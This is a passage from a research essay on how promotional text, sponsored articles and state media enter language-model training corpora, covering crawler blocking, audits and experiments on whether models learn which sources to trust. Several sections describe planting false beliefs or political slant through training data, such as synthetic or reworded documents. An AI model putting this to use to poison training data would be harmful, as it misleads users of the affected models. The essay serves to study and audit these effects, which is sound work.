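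Unreliability may not explain why commercial text did badly, since the model trained on news also did poorly and the one trained on opinion came fourth. Adding opinion to a mixture of instructions and descriptions improved the results considerably, even though the opinion register includes blogs and sermons. Models score higher on the benchmarks when their training text resembles the questions or covers the same facts, and none of the benchmarks measures whether a model treats sellers' claims as true. Myntti and colleagues also never added informational persuasion to a mixture of other registers, so their results don't show whether a corpus is worse when a tenth of it is such text.

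Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of formats and used the results to predict the best mixture for two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag. The predicted mixture had almost no spam and cut organisational news from 3.4 to 0.6 percent, but it also cut news articles from 9.0 to 3.1 percent and nearly doubled the share of listicles. Training on it raised the average score of a model with about a billion parameters from 51.6 to 53.4 percent across nine benchmarks. The mixture also contained far more tutorials and academic writing, so the gain can't be credited to the reduction in promotional text alone.

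Developers who choose their data for such benchmarks will tend to remove journalism along with advertising. Their models may then train on less promotional text, but not on a larger proportion of independent reporting to compare it with.

### Press releases written with AI

Companies now write part of this material with language models. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, analysed 537,413 corporate press releases from three distribution services, dated from January 2022 onwards. Their method estimates how much of a whole collection AI wrote or substantially modified, rather than classifying each release. The estimate was 2 to 3 percent for releases dated before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and these false positives indicate the size of the method's error.

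By December 2023 the estimate had reached 24.3 percent for Newswire and 16.4 percent for PR Newswire, and it stayed near those levels until the data ended in September 2024. The third service, PRWeb, levelled off at around 15 percent. Liang and colleagues suggest that adoption may have stopped growing, or that text from newer models may have become harder to detect. The figures are now more than two years old and are a poor guide to the present share, because models have improved so much since then.

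AI-written style is not a useful sign of promotion, though, because the same method attributed 17.7 percent of consumers' complaints about financial companies to AI, slightly more than it did for PR Newswire.

AI may do more to worsen the problem of copies. A PR firm once had to pay a writer to produce five versions of a press release, but a language model can now write them for almost nothing. Five reworded versions share few word sequences, so a deduplication program would probably keep them all, and they would look even more like independent reports than the reprints described earlier. Liang and colleagues did not measure how often companies do this.

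### Which websites block AI crawlers

The mix of text also depends on which sites let crawlers in. A site can list the crawlers it wants to keep out in its robots.txt file. Compliance is voluntary, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl all complied. If publishers of reporting block crawlers more often than sellers do, new crawls will contain a larger proportion of commercial text, even if companies publish no more of it.

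News publishers are more likely to block AI crawlers. Longpre and colleagues estimate that by April 2024, sites supplying nearly 45 percent of the news text in their sample of large sources had fully blocked at least one AI organisation's crawler, up from 3 percent a year earlier. In 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most-visited websites and 3,668 news outlets assessed by the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check. They focused on GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data.

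| Type of site | Share that blocks GPTBot |
|---|---|
| News outlets rated high for factual reporting | 55.4% |
| News outlets rated mixed | 8.4% |
| News outlets rated low | 3.7% |
| All rated news outlets | 34.2% |
| Shopping sites | 4.0% |

Applying these rates to WebOrganizer's figures gives a rough estimate of how blocking could change the ratio of promotional text to news. Before any blocking, the corpus has 18.8 tokens in the four organisational and promotional formats for every 9.0 tokens of news, a ratio of about 2.1. If a crawler lost 34.2 percent of the news and 4.0 percent of the text in those four formats, the ratio would rise to 18.0 to 5.9, or about 3. This assumes that blocked sites have as much text as open ones and that companies and universities block crawlers at the same rate as shops.

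The change was smaller in the one direct test. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed all text in the FineWeb-Edu corpus from sites that were blocking AI crawlers by January 2025, which was 8 percent of the tokens. They labelled the rest with WebOrganizer and found fewer news articles, more personal blogs and little other change in format. FineWeb-Edu contains relatively few product pages, so a less heavily filtered corpus might have shifted more.

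Blocking also leaves some of the targeted text in the corpus. Originally, 0.354 percent of documents shared a long word-for-word passage with the New York Times. After the removal, 0.267 percent still did, in many cases because other sites had republished the newspaper's text.

Fan and colleagues then trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on both versions of the corpus. The two models scored about the same on tests of general knowledge, as did a third trained without text from 1,158 news publishers. But the model trained on the corpus that respected the blocks was worse at handling factual claims that people had altered to mislead it. The researchers think this may be because its training data contained fewer newspaper articles. If they are right, removing journalism from training data could make a model worse at handling false claims without lowering its score on the usual benchmarks.

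Longer-term data are consistent with the blocking figures. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the FineWeb releases from 2020 and 2025 and found that the share of tokens from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent. Other changes in what Common Crawl collected during those five years may explain some of the decline.

People who pay to distribute a message have a reason not to block crawlers, but there is no direct evidence that this is why commercial sites are open to them. Only 55.6 percent of the top million sites have a robots.txt file, and a shop without one may never have considered whether to block crawlers. Neither Longpre and colleagues nor Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report how press-release wires treat AI crawlers.

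The effect of blocking on disguised promotion is even less clear. Newspapers that block crawlers also withhold their sponsored features, but outlets with poor ratings for factual reporting rarely block crawlers. If those outlets also sell more unlabelled promotional articles, the share of disguised promotion in new crawls will rise, but none of these studies measured how many they sell.

### Finding sponsored articles on news sites

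All of these methods would probably miss the smartphone banking article that Bank of America sponsored in the Las Vegas Review-Journal. A count by website would record it as newspaper text, because it shares a domain with the paper's reporting. WebOrganizer has no format for sponsored articles. It defines a news article as one written by journalists and published by a news organisation, and a model given only the text and address can do little to check who wrote it.

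Classifiers that look for promotional language have a different problem, which is that human annotators can miss advertising. Most readers didn't recognise the banking article as advertising even when it was labelled, so annotators who saw only its text probably wouldn't either, and a classifier trained on their answers would make the same mistake.

Such classifiers also raise false alarms, for instance over an enthusiastic review that nobody paid for. This matters a great deal if paid articles are rare. Suppose that 1 percent of the articles on news sites are paid, and that a classifier catches 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the genuine ones. It will flag 5.85 percent of all articles, nearly six times the true share, and only about 15 percent of those it flags will be paid. An auditor who knows both error rates can correct the total:

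true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 1 percent. But to learn the error rates, the auditor needs articles whose funding is known from evidence outside the text.

A better audit could start from the original web pages and work forwards:

1. **Sample pages from news sites.** Hagar and Bandy's lists of web addresses would allow a random sample from each of three corpora. If 1 percent of articles are paid, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 100 of them, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2 percentage points.
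2. **Look for disclosures in the original HTML.** Common Crawl archives pages before anyone extracts the text, so labels that extraction removes are still there. The search should cover image descriptions, section headers, web addresses and linked notices as well as the article itself.
3. **Compare unlabelled articles with known promotional text.** Press releases are available in bulk from the wires, and auditors could also collect articles from firms such as Brandpoint.
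4. **Investigate some of the rest by hand.** Researchers could look into bylines, ask outlets about particular articles and search for the same author's work on company websites.
5. **Follow the paid articles into the finished corpus.** This would show how many survive filtering and how many of those still have their labels.

The third step can't rely on the Jaccard similarity, because that falls when a newspaper adds its own material to a release. An auditor who wants to know whether an article B contains a release A can instead calculate the share of A's word sequences that appear in B:

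containment = |A ∩ B| / |A|

If a newspaper prints a release in full and adds an equal number of new sequences, the Jaccard similarity is only 0.5, but the containment of the release in the article is 1. Many outlets run releases for free, so a match shows where the words came from but not that anybody paid the newspaper. The audit should therefore count reprinted releases separately from paid placements.

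The total for paid placements would still be a minimum, because no step would detect an original article with no label and no record of payment. Auditors could estimate how many they were missing by testing the method on articles already known to be paid for, such as those in the FTC's case against Creaxion and Inside Publications.

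## Training experiments on learning which sources are reliable

Paid articles in a training corpus are unlabeled, so a model that discounts them has to learn during training which ones they are. It might learn this if text from unreliable sources tends to conflict with the rest of the corpus. Researchers have tested the idea mostly with invented facts and sources, which let them control how often each source is right.

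### Two random tags

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) gave the first clear demonstration of a language model learning which sources are reliable. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters already trained on a large general corpus, by continuing its training on a small dataset of their own. The dataset has six questions about each of 4,000 famous people, on topics such as occupation, nationality and date of birth.

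The researchers replaced each name with an alias, a random string such as "xyz". A separate "definition" linked the alias to a person and began with a tag, another random string that stood for a source. In "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", the source is "qwerty" and the claim is that xyz is Cleopatra. Because the tags were random, the model started with no reason to prefer one source to another.

Training then had two stages:

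1. **The sources build up a record.** The model trained on definitions and on questions and answers about the same aliases. When a definition carried the reliable tag, the answers fitted the person it named, so if xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". When it carried the unreliable tag, the answers fitted somebody else. Definitions and answers were in separate documents, and the model had to connect them.
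2. **The sources make new claims.** The model trained only on definitions, with new aliases and new people. This stage contained no questions or answers, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the two tags differently.

The researchers then asked about the new aliases. The model answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 repetitions with different random strings, and it was larger when they asked "What is the name of xyz?"

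During training, the model predicted the wording of both kinds of definition equally well, but it used the content of one kind more than the other to answer other questions. This is close to the difference between predicting a text and believing it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training changed what the model learned from later text.

The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with size. This may be partly because the test requires background knowledge that small models often lack, such as the fact that Socrates did not live in the UK. The researchers also found the effect in three other language models, in a second dataset about films and books, and in an image classifier. A tiny model they trained from scratch on number puzzles showed a weak effect.

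The second stage also included definitions with a tag that the model had never seen. On the direct question about names, the model did better with these than with definitions from the source that had always been right, and this result remains unexplained. When the researchers merged the two stages into one, the model again did better with the reliable tag. If the two-stage result carried over to the web, a model could give a new site as much credence as an established newspaper, and promoters could exploit this by setting up new sites.

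### What could produce the difference

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main hypothesis concerns gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a training example pushes the model's parameters. Let g_D be the gradient for a definition and g_Q the gradient for a question about the same alias. If the model takes one small training step of size η on the definition, its loss on the question (the penalty for predicting the answer badly) changes by roughly

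change in loss ≈ −η × (g_D · g_Q)

When the gradients g_D and g_Q point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer. If the dot product is near zero, the model can learn to recite the definition without getting better at answering the question.

During stage one, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, the researchers measured how well the gradient directions matched for those definitions. The match was closer for definitions with the reliable tag. The evidence for a cause is weaker. Theory suggests that training in small batches encourages gradients to line up, and the effect shrank as batches grew, but the model's performance on everything else also fell.

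The model might instead store the tag with the fact and check it when answering. To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the tag from the model's internal activity while it processed a question. The probe failed with the standard word order, so the model probably wasn't looking up the source at that point. If models learn from web text in the same way, telling a chatbot to ignore what it learned from advertisements may do little, because it may no longer have any record of which facts came from them.

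### Newspaper style and invented newspapers

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, extended the idea from six-character codes, which real sources don't have, to features that resemble those of real text. They wrote biographies of 1,000 fictional people, giving each person two incompatible sets of facts, each in a different style, and fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on both. They then counted how often the model gave each version the higher probability.

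The model preferred the newspaper version to the novel-style version 63.9 percent of the time, and to the social media version 60.7 percent of the time. It had no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. It preferred correctly spelled text to poorly spelled text 59.5 percent of the time. In a family of Pythia models, the preference for newspaper style over social media style grew with model size. A press release or sponsored feature written in a newspaper's style would presumably share this advantage.

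Li and colleagues suspected that models prefer newspaper style because facts in that style more often agree with other text. They tested this by starting each biography with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups. For some people, they added biographies that named no source and agreed with one group or the other. For the remaining people, the model saw only one biography from each group.

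When the additional biographies backed both groups equally, the model had almost no preference between the groups' claims about the remaining people. When most of them backed one group, the model favoured that group's claims about people for whom it had no other evidence. It could also learn that volumes of "Global News" numbered below 1,000 were corroborated more often than later ones. Its preference for newspaper style disappeared when corroboration was balanced, and reversed when the novels were corroborated nine times as often as the newspapers.

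*Believe It or Not* (2025) found much less sensitivity to sources. Its researchers fine-tuned models on realistic synthetic documents that all supported the same false fact. They rewrote the documents to credit the claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable fictional ones, or to nobody, but this made no difference to how far the models accepted the fact. It mattered more whether the documents were consistent and stated the fact directly. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, though this also made the documents more generic.

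These results can be reconciled. Li and colleagues' invented newspapers disagreed, and one group had a better record, so a newspaper's name helped predict which facts would appear elsewhere. In *Believe It or Not* the documents agreed, so the names didn't help predict the facts, and any effect would have had to come from associations the model already had. The situation is similar to the one in *Believe It or Not* when a company's press releases dominate the writing about its product.

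The same experiments suggest that reworded press releases could teach a model a false claim. When the researchers replaced their varied documents with paraphrases of a single summary, models were about as likely to accept the false fact when asked about it directly. Variety did affect whether the belief spread to related subjects. The less implausible facts generally took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. That would be a lot of press coverage, but software could easily generate that much text.

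### When most of the corpus is junk

Unreliable sources could also do harm by using up a model's capacity to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity by training models from scratch on biographies of fictional people and calculating how many bits of information about those people each model had stored. Models stored about one bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times during training.

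They then diluted the useful text to an eighth of the training tokens. The rest were biographies from a pool of 100 million people, so large that the same person rarely appeared twice and the model could learn almost nothing about any of them. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the model's capacity for useful facts fell by as much as a factor of 20. For a model with 100 million parameters, that is a drop from 100 million bits to roughly 5 million.

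Putting the same special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, or to about 50 million bits in this example, even though the model was never told what the token meant. With the token and 300 encounters per fact, the model did as well as one trained without junk for 100 encounters per fact. Without the token, it needed more than 1,000 encounters per fact to do as well.

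Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to putting "wikipedia.org" before every paragraph of Wikipedia. They found that marking all the junk with one token also worked, but doubted that this would be practical because junk comes from so many sites. Advertising is a partial exception because publishers could put the same word on all of it, but in practice their labels vary, and text extraction can remove them.

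Widely distributed advertising differs from this junk because its claims recur. The junk was harmful because its facts almost never did. When Allen-Zhu and Li limited the junk to biographies of 1,000 people, so that the same facts recurred in different words, it did no harm to the useful knowledge. A press release on 200 sites is closer to that case. The model can learn its claims using little capacity, which leaves more for other facts, but it still learns the claims. The junk biographies were no less true than the useful ones, so the experiment tests the effect of repetition, not accuracy.

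### Training with web addresses attached

Web crawls record each page's address, but developers usually leave it out of the training text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduces MeCo, a method that places the site's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90 percent of training. The model is not trained to predict the domain itself. The last 10 percent of training omits the domain so that the finished model also works without it.

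A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 percent on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.7 percent for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to match it, so MeCo used a third less data. Gao and colleagues saw gains in models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, although they trained each model only once.

One of the ten tests was TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. The score rose from 35.2 to 38.5 percent with addresses. But it also rose to 37.8 percent when the researchers trained an ordinary model on more data, so addresses may not have helped with truthfulness in particular.

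The finished model had also learned to associate different sites with different kinds of text. It scored 60.9 percent on a test of common sense when each question followed the address of factmonster.com, a trivia website, compared with 53.6 percent with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board, and 54.7 percent with no address. Made-up addresses that suited the subject of each test also raised scores. A content farm named like a local newspaper might benefit from the same kind of association, though the names in these tests may just have suggested quizzes.

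The model did not need real site names to train faster. When the researchers replaced each domain with a random string, so that every Wikipedia page carried the same meaningless code, the average was again 56.7 percent. Showing the model which documents belong together was enough. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may then give priority to the more useful groups, which would resemble learning whom to trust, or may just organise the material better without judging its quality.

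Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several kinds of information about each document. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, the corpus of educational web pages discussed earlier. A model trained on 60 billion tokens with full URLs attached had the same average test score as one trained on 100 billion tokens without them. There was hardly any benefit unless the prompt included worked examples, of which the tests used five. They found no benefit from the MeCo method, possibly because they used different data, models and tests.

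Quality scores and labels for topic and format did not improve test scores. The format labels came from WebOrganizer, so they marked some of the commercial text as commercial. But FineWeb-Edu contains little openly commercial text, and none of the tests measured whether the model relied less on sellers' claims.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a later study by an overlapping team, revised part of that conclusion, finding that the earlier labels had been too coarse. Training sped up with scores on a scale of about 25 steps instead of three, and with free-form descriptions of topic and format instead of labels from a fixed list. The researchers also tested which parts of a web address mattered.

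| Information placed before each document | Average on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full address | 47.7% |
| Only the opening "https://" | 46.6% |
| Only the domain, such as en.wikipedia.org | 47.2% |
| Only the path after it, such as /wiki/Metadata | 46.9% |
| Quality score, 3 levels | 46.6% |
| Quality score, fine scale | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, fixed categories | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3% |

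The domain and the path each helped a little, but neither helped as much as the full address. The path often summarises the page, while the domain reflects its general type and quality. The differences are small, and a gain of one percentage point on school-style tests does not show that a model has learned which sources to trust.

*Beyond URLs* also reports an experiment that put the same five blank tokens before every document. The tokens contained no information, yet training became somewhat faster. The model's attention to them followed different patterns for documents of high, medium and low quality, so it was distinguishing documents by something related to quality without being given labels.

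### Useful for prediction, or true

In all of these experiments, a source counts as useful if learning from it helps the model predict other text. In the gradient formula, a document is more useful the more closely its gradient aligns with those of other documents. The formula doesn't measure whether the document is true. Useful documents are likely to be true when the other documents reflect the facts independently, as documents about the capital of France usually do.

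Promotion can break this connection, because models also learn to predict copies of press releases. Suppose nine sites publish reworded versions of a company's claim about its battery, and one laboratory contradicts it. Li and colleagues used the same nine-to-one ratio to reverse a model's preference for newspaper style. If the same effect applied to sources, a model would come to rely more on the company and less on the laboratory.

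Krasheninnikov and colleagues see a similar risk in conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings, which can look well supported because many people repeat them. The risk is smaller for products with plenty of independent writing about them.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training favours true statements when false ones are just as common. He trained models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. The errors were random in some corpora, while in others they all followed one false rule and so were consistent with each other.

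Krestnikov measured how much probability the model gave to the correct solution compared with every error that could have appeared:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error)]

A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50 percent. Many earlier studies compared the correct answer with only one error, which can be misleading. If there are 12 possible errors, a model with no preference for truth may assign a probability of 50 percent to the correct answer and about 4 percent to each error, so the correct answer comes out as more likely in every comparison.

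With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a 59.0 percent share, while smaller models showed no preference for it. The one-error comparison would have suggested a success rate of 87.4 percent. With a consistent false rule, the share was 48.8 percent in the largest model and slightly lower in the others, which shows no preference for the truth. Correct answers did modestly better against a false rule of another design, and Krestnikov has no explanation for that. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, errors that followed a learnable pattern lowered the share of correct answers from about 55 percent to about 43 percent.

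Independent reviewers who misjudge a battery will probably be wrong in different ways, as with the random errors, while a marketing department repeats the same wrong figure every time. The comparison is loose, because a model can check arithmetic against other arithmetic but can't check claims about a battery that way. If anything, this difference makes the marketing case harder for the model.

### Paid articles on a trusted site

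Suppose, more optimistically, that a model does learn how accurate each website is. A newspaper's reporting is right 90 percent of the time, the contested claims in its sponsored features are right 50 percent of the time, and sponsored features make up 5 percent of its articles. The accuracy of the site as a whole is then

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.88

A model that treated everything on the domain as 88 percent reliable would be almost right about the reporting but would greatly overestimate the reliability of the advertising. It would overestimate sponsored features even more at a newspaper whose reporting was more reliable.

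Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a version of this test that was not designed to study advertising. They varied how often the tags matched the truth, so that the good source was sometimes wrong and the bad source was right equally often. When the tags matched the truth in 95 percent of cases, the model absorbed the good source's false definitions more than the bad source's true ones, even though it had trained on answers that contradicted those false definitions. When the tags were no better than chance, the model ignored them and relied on the answers.

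Full URLs could help a model tell sponsored features from reporting if the publisher kept the features under a path such as /sponsored/. The domain-only version of MeCo leaves out the path, so it would lose this distinction. Even a full URL can't help with a paid article that the publisher files among its ordinary news.

The disclosure label is the obvious candidate for a tag, if it survives text extraction. It would probably have to come before the article, because these models process text in order and a notice at the bottom can't affect how they represent the words above it. When Li and colleagues moved the newspaper's name from the start of each biography to the end, the model's internal representations no longer separated the trustworthy group from the other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found little or no effect when the tag came last.

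Even a correctly placed label may not stop a model from believing the content. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, fine-tuned models on documents that flagged a claim as false, and the models came to believe the claim. "Paid post" is a much weaker warning than a statement that the claim is false. In a small test, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used "is" and "isn't" as tags, without a first training stage to establish how reliable each tag was. The model learned names better from the "is" statements, but did no better on questions about the people's lives.

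In an informal follow-up to *Negation Neglect*, posted in *gabeorosan's Shortform*, LessWrong user gabeorosan tested different ways of warning models that a document was false. A line saying that the document below was false mostly had no effect. Belief fell significantly when the text credited the document to a known fiction author or had a credible expert reject it. The user guesses that models respond better to framings similar to those in their earlier training data. By that reasoning, a sponsorship label would work only if that data had included many sponsored articles with their labels intact, along with independent text that contradicted their claims.

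### An experiment that would settle it

No published study appears to have trained some models on matched editorial and sponsored articles with their labels, and others on the same articles without them. The experiment is feasible, and most of its design could come from the two-stage method of Krasheninnikov and colleagues.

1. **Create the products.** Researchers invent several thousand products and decide which of them work. Since the products are fictional, the model can't know anything about them beforehand.
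2. **Write the articles.** Some are editorial and the rest are sponsored, with the same rates of payment and praise as in the earlier example of a single favourable article. Both kinds appear under the same newspaper's name, in the same style and at the same length.
3. **Let the model see the record.** For most products, the corpus also includes laboratory results or customer complaints that reveal whether the product works.
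4. **Introduce new products.** The model then reads a single favourable article about each of a new set of products, with no other evidence, and the researchers ask whether the product works.

Separate models would train on versions of the corpus that differ only in which articles carry the label "Paid post". One version keeps the label at the top of each sponsored article, another deletes it, and a third puts the same number of labels on randomly chosen articles, to check that the phrase alone has no effect.

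Because the researchers set all the rates, they know in advance what the model should believe. If the labels are accurate, belief in a new product should be 63 percent after an editorial article and 30 percent after a sponsored one. If the labels are deleted or assigned at random, it should be 46 percent after either kind. A model that ignored accurate labels would give the same answer for both kinds of article, and one that overreacted to them would have a belief below 30 percent after a sponsored article. Including a few neutral claims, such as dimensions and prices, would show whether the model discounts only claims the sponsor has a reason to inflate.

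The number of products needed in each group depends on the smallest gap the researchers want to detect. For a gap *d* between two groups whose average belief is *p*, the usual formula for an 80 percent chance of detecting it is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

If *p* is 50 percent and *d* is 5 percentage points, each group needs about 1,600 products, fewer than the number of people in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' dataset. This calculation treats each product as a separate yes-or-no answer, so the researchers would also need to repeat the training several times.

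Another version would separate usefulness from truth. In step 3, the researchers could add nine reworded copies of each sponsored article for every laboratory result, without changing the accuracy of either. If the model then believed sponsored articles about new products more than before, repetition would have increased its trust in sponsors. If its beliefs stayed near 30 percent, it would have learned to give the copies little weight. None of the experiments so far has shown a model doing this.

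Researchers could run the same comparison with real articles, starting from the kind of audit outlined earlier. A university could supply the computing, since Fan and colleagues trained more than a dozen models of 1.5 billion parameters for their comparisons. Finding enough paid articles with independent evidence about their claims would be harder. Models of that size are also barely larger than those in which Krasheninnikov and colleagues first noticed the effect, so a null result would be weak evidence about much larger models.

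## State media in training data, the closest measured case

Researchers have traced text from state media, meaning news outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence, into a training corpus and on to a model's answers. No published study appears to have done the same for paid articles on a newspaper's website. In both cases, an interested party pays for text in the form of news, and some of it appears in ordinary newspapers alongside their own reporting.

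### From government scripts to training text

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report six studies, five about China, in *State media control influences large language models*. They started with two collections of text. The first holds about 530,000 articles that ran in Communist Party and commercial newspapers and that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The second holds about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users the official thought of Xi Jinping, China's leader.

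The first study searched for this text in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus. A web page counted as a match if its five-word sequences had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 with those of a state article. For two documents of equal length with no repeated sequences, that means sharing at least a fifth of their sequences. This is a loose standard, but when two research assistants checked pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one judged that 86 percent involved copying and the other 95 percent.

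About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent. The rate was much higher, from 3.3 to 24 percent, for pages that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. The rate for pages about soccer and the weather was close to the overall rate.

Only 12 percent of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so an audit limited to those sites would have missed the rest. The count of press-release wires suggested earlier would likewise miss copies on other sites. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site, a machinery manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. Most of the matching pages shared only some passages or stock official phrases with the state articles.

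When Waight and colleagues searched for copied Wikipedia text by the same method, they found it in 0.13 percent of documents, so 1.64 percent is about 12 times as high. They also point out that 1.64 percent is about 41 times the share of pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, but that compares copied text with a count of web addresses.

Developers of commercial models might have removed all this text before training. The second study therefore tested whether five OpenAI and Anthropic models had memorised it. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially typical of state media and gave each model the first ten words. They counted a phrase as memorised if the model's completion was close enough to the real ending:

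edit distance = character changes needed / length of the longer text < 0.4

The models completed 3 to almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. A model could have learned official slogans without training on the articles, so the researchers also tested three-sentence passages chosen at random from scripted articles. The models reproduced some of these too, which is good evidence that the text was in the training data. But a model can reproduce a passage without relying on it to answer questions.

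### Training a model on more state media

The third study is the only one of the six that changed a model's training data, so it provides the direct causal evidence. The researchers continued training three versions of Llama 2 13B, an older open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained one on scripted articles, one on unscripted articles from the state-controlled press, and one on ordinary Chinese web pages. The unscripted articles matched the scripted ones in topic, year and length. All three versions then received the same instruction-following training in English.

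The researchers gave each version of the model 144 Chinese-language prompts about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the answer from a model without the extra Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The other two collections also made answers more favourable to the government, but by less.

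After 64,000 training documents, the researchers asked each version whether China was an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on web pages answered that it was. The version trained on scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

Unscripted news about similar events had a smaller effect, so neither the subject nor the language can fully explain the result. Waight and colleagues suspect that consistent phrasing makes a message easier for a model to learn. That would fit Krestnikov's finding that errors are harder for a model to reject when they all follow the same rule.

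The experiment probably overstates the effect in a commercial model. The scripted articles came near the end of training, and later text tends to influence a model more. Llama 2 had also seen little other Chinese text that could offset their influence. The 80 percent figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much.

### The same question in two languages

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, so the fourth study used a pattern from the third, in which the extra training had its largest effects on answers in Chinese and in languages with a similar script, such as Japanese. If state media had influenced commercial models too, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

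Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, all translated into one language so that they couldn't tell which language the prompt had been in. On average, 75.3 percent of them picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China. For prompts about other subjects, the figure was 52.8 percent, no different from guessing. When a language model judged answers from Claude models, it picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 68.8 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus, a larger model of the same period. The fifth study found the same tendency in answers to questions that people had asked about Xi or the Communist Party, 822 of them from ChatGPT logs and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites.

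Because the researchers chose the language of each prompt, these audits show that language affected the answers, but not that state media was the reason. Chinese text that officials didn't script may also be more favourable to China, and developers may train their models differently in each language. The prompts about other subjects rule out only a general tendency for the models to answer more positively in Chinese.

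The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour the people in power. The pattern did not appear in questions about the United States and China, so it was specific to the country whose language the researchers used. The result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many other ways.

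These models were old by the time the paper appeared. Messing, one of its authors, reran the main tests on newer models, which completed the state media phrases at much higher rates. Every one was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89.

*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026), the researchers' summary in Good Authority, acknowledges that no single study proves the claim and reports no evidence that governments had been trying to influence language models. If the explanation is right, text that governments wrote for human readers changed the models as a side effect.

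### Counting state media by website

For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched the FineWeb corpora for every page from the websites of known state media outlets, from the BBC to Russia's RT. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million articles in 114 languages. About half are repeat captures of the same page in different crawls, so removing them leaves 58 million.

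State media supplied only 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the English pages in each crawl. If news is about 9 percent of a cleaned crawl, as in the WebOrganizer breakdown, state media would be roughly 2 to 7 percent of the news. This is a loose estimate, because the state media figure counts pages and the WebOrganizer figure counts tokens.

Li, Haider and colleagues also sorted the outlets into editorially independent and state-controlled. The state-controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Multiplying the published figures does not show the flood of propaganda that this rise might suggest.

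| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets had a slightly larger share of the whole crawl in 2025 than in 2013, while independent outlets had almost disappeared. An earlier increase in controlled media came in 2016, when their page count more than doubled. But Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the later rise, from around 2024, to independent publishers opting out of crawlers. The blocking described earlier can therefore drastically change the mix of sources.

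The result also depends on how the researchers classified outlets. They applied the 2025 labels to every year, although the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, moved from independent to controlled in that edition. Under the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises, from 33 to 82 percent, but the trend is less extreme. An audit of promotional content would face the same problem in classifying any large publisher whose reviews earn commissions.

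State media supplies 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of Belarusian ones, but only 1.0 percent of Russian pages and 0.2 percent of Chinese ones. The Chinese figure is far below the 1.64 percent that Waight and colleagues found. The two studies used different corpora and lists of state sources, but much of the gap may come from state text copied onto other websites, which a count by website misses.

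### Retrieving one government's news

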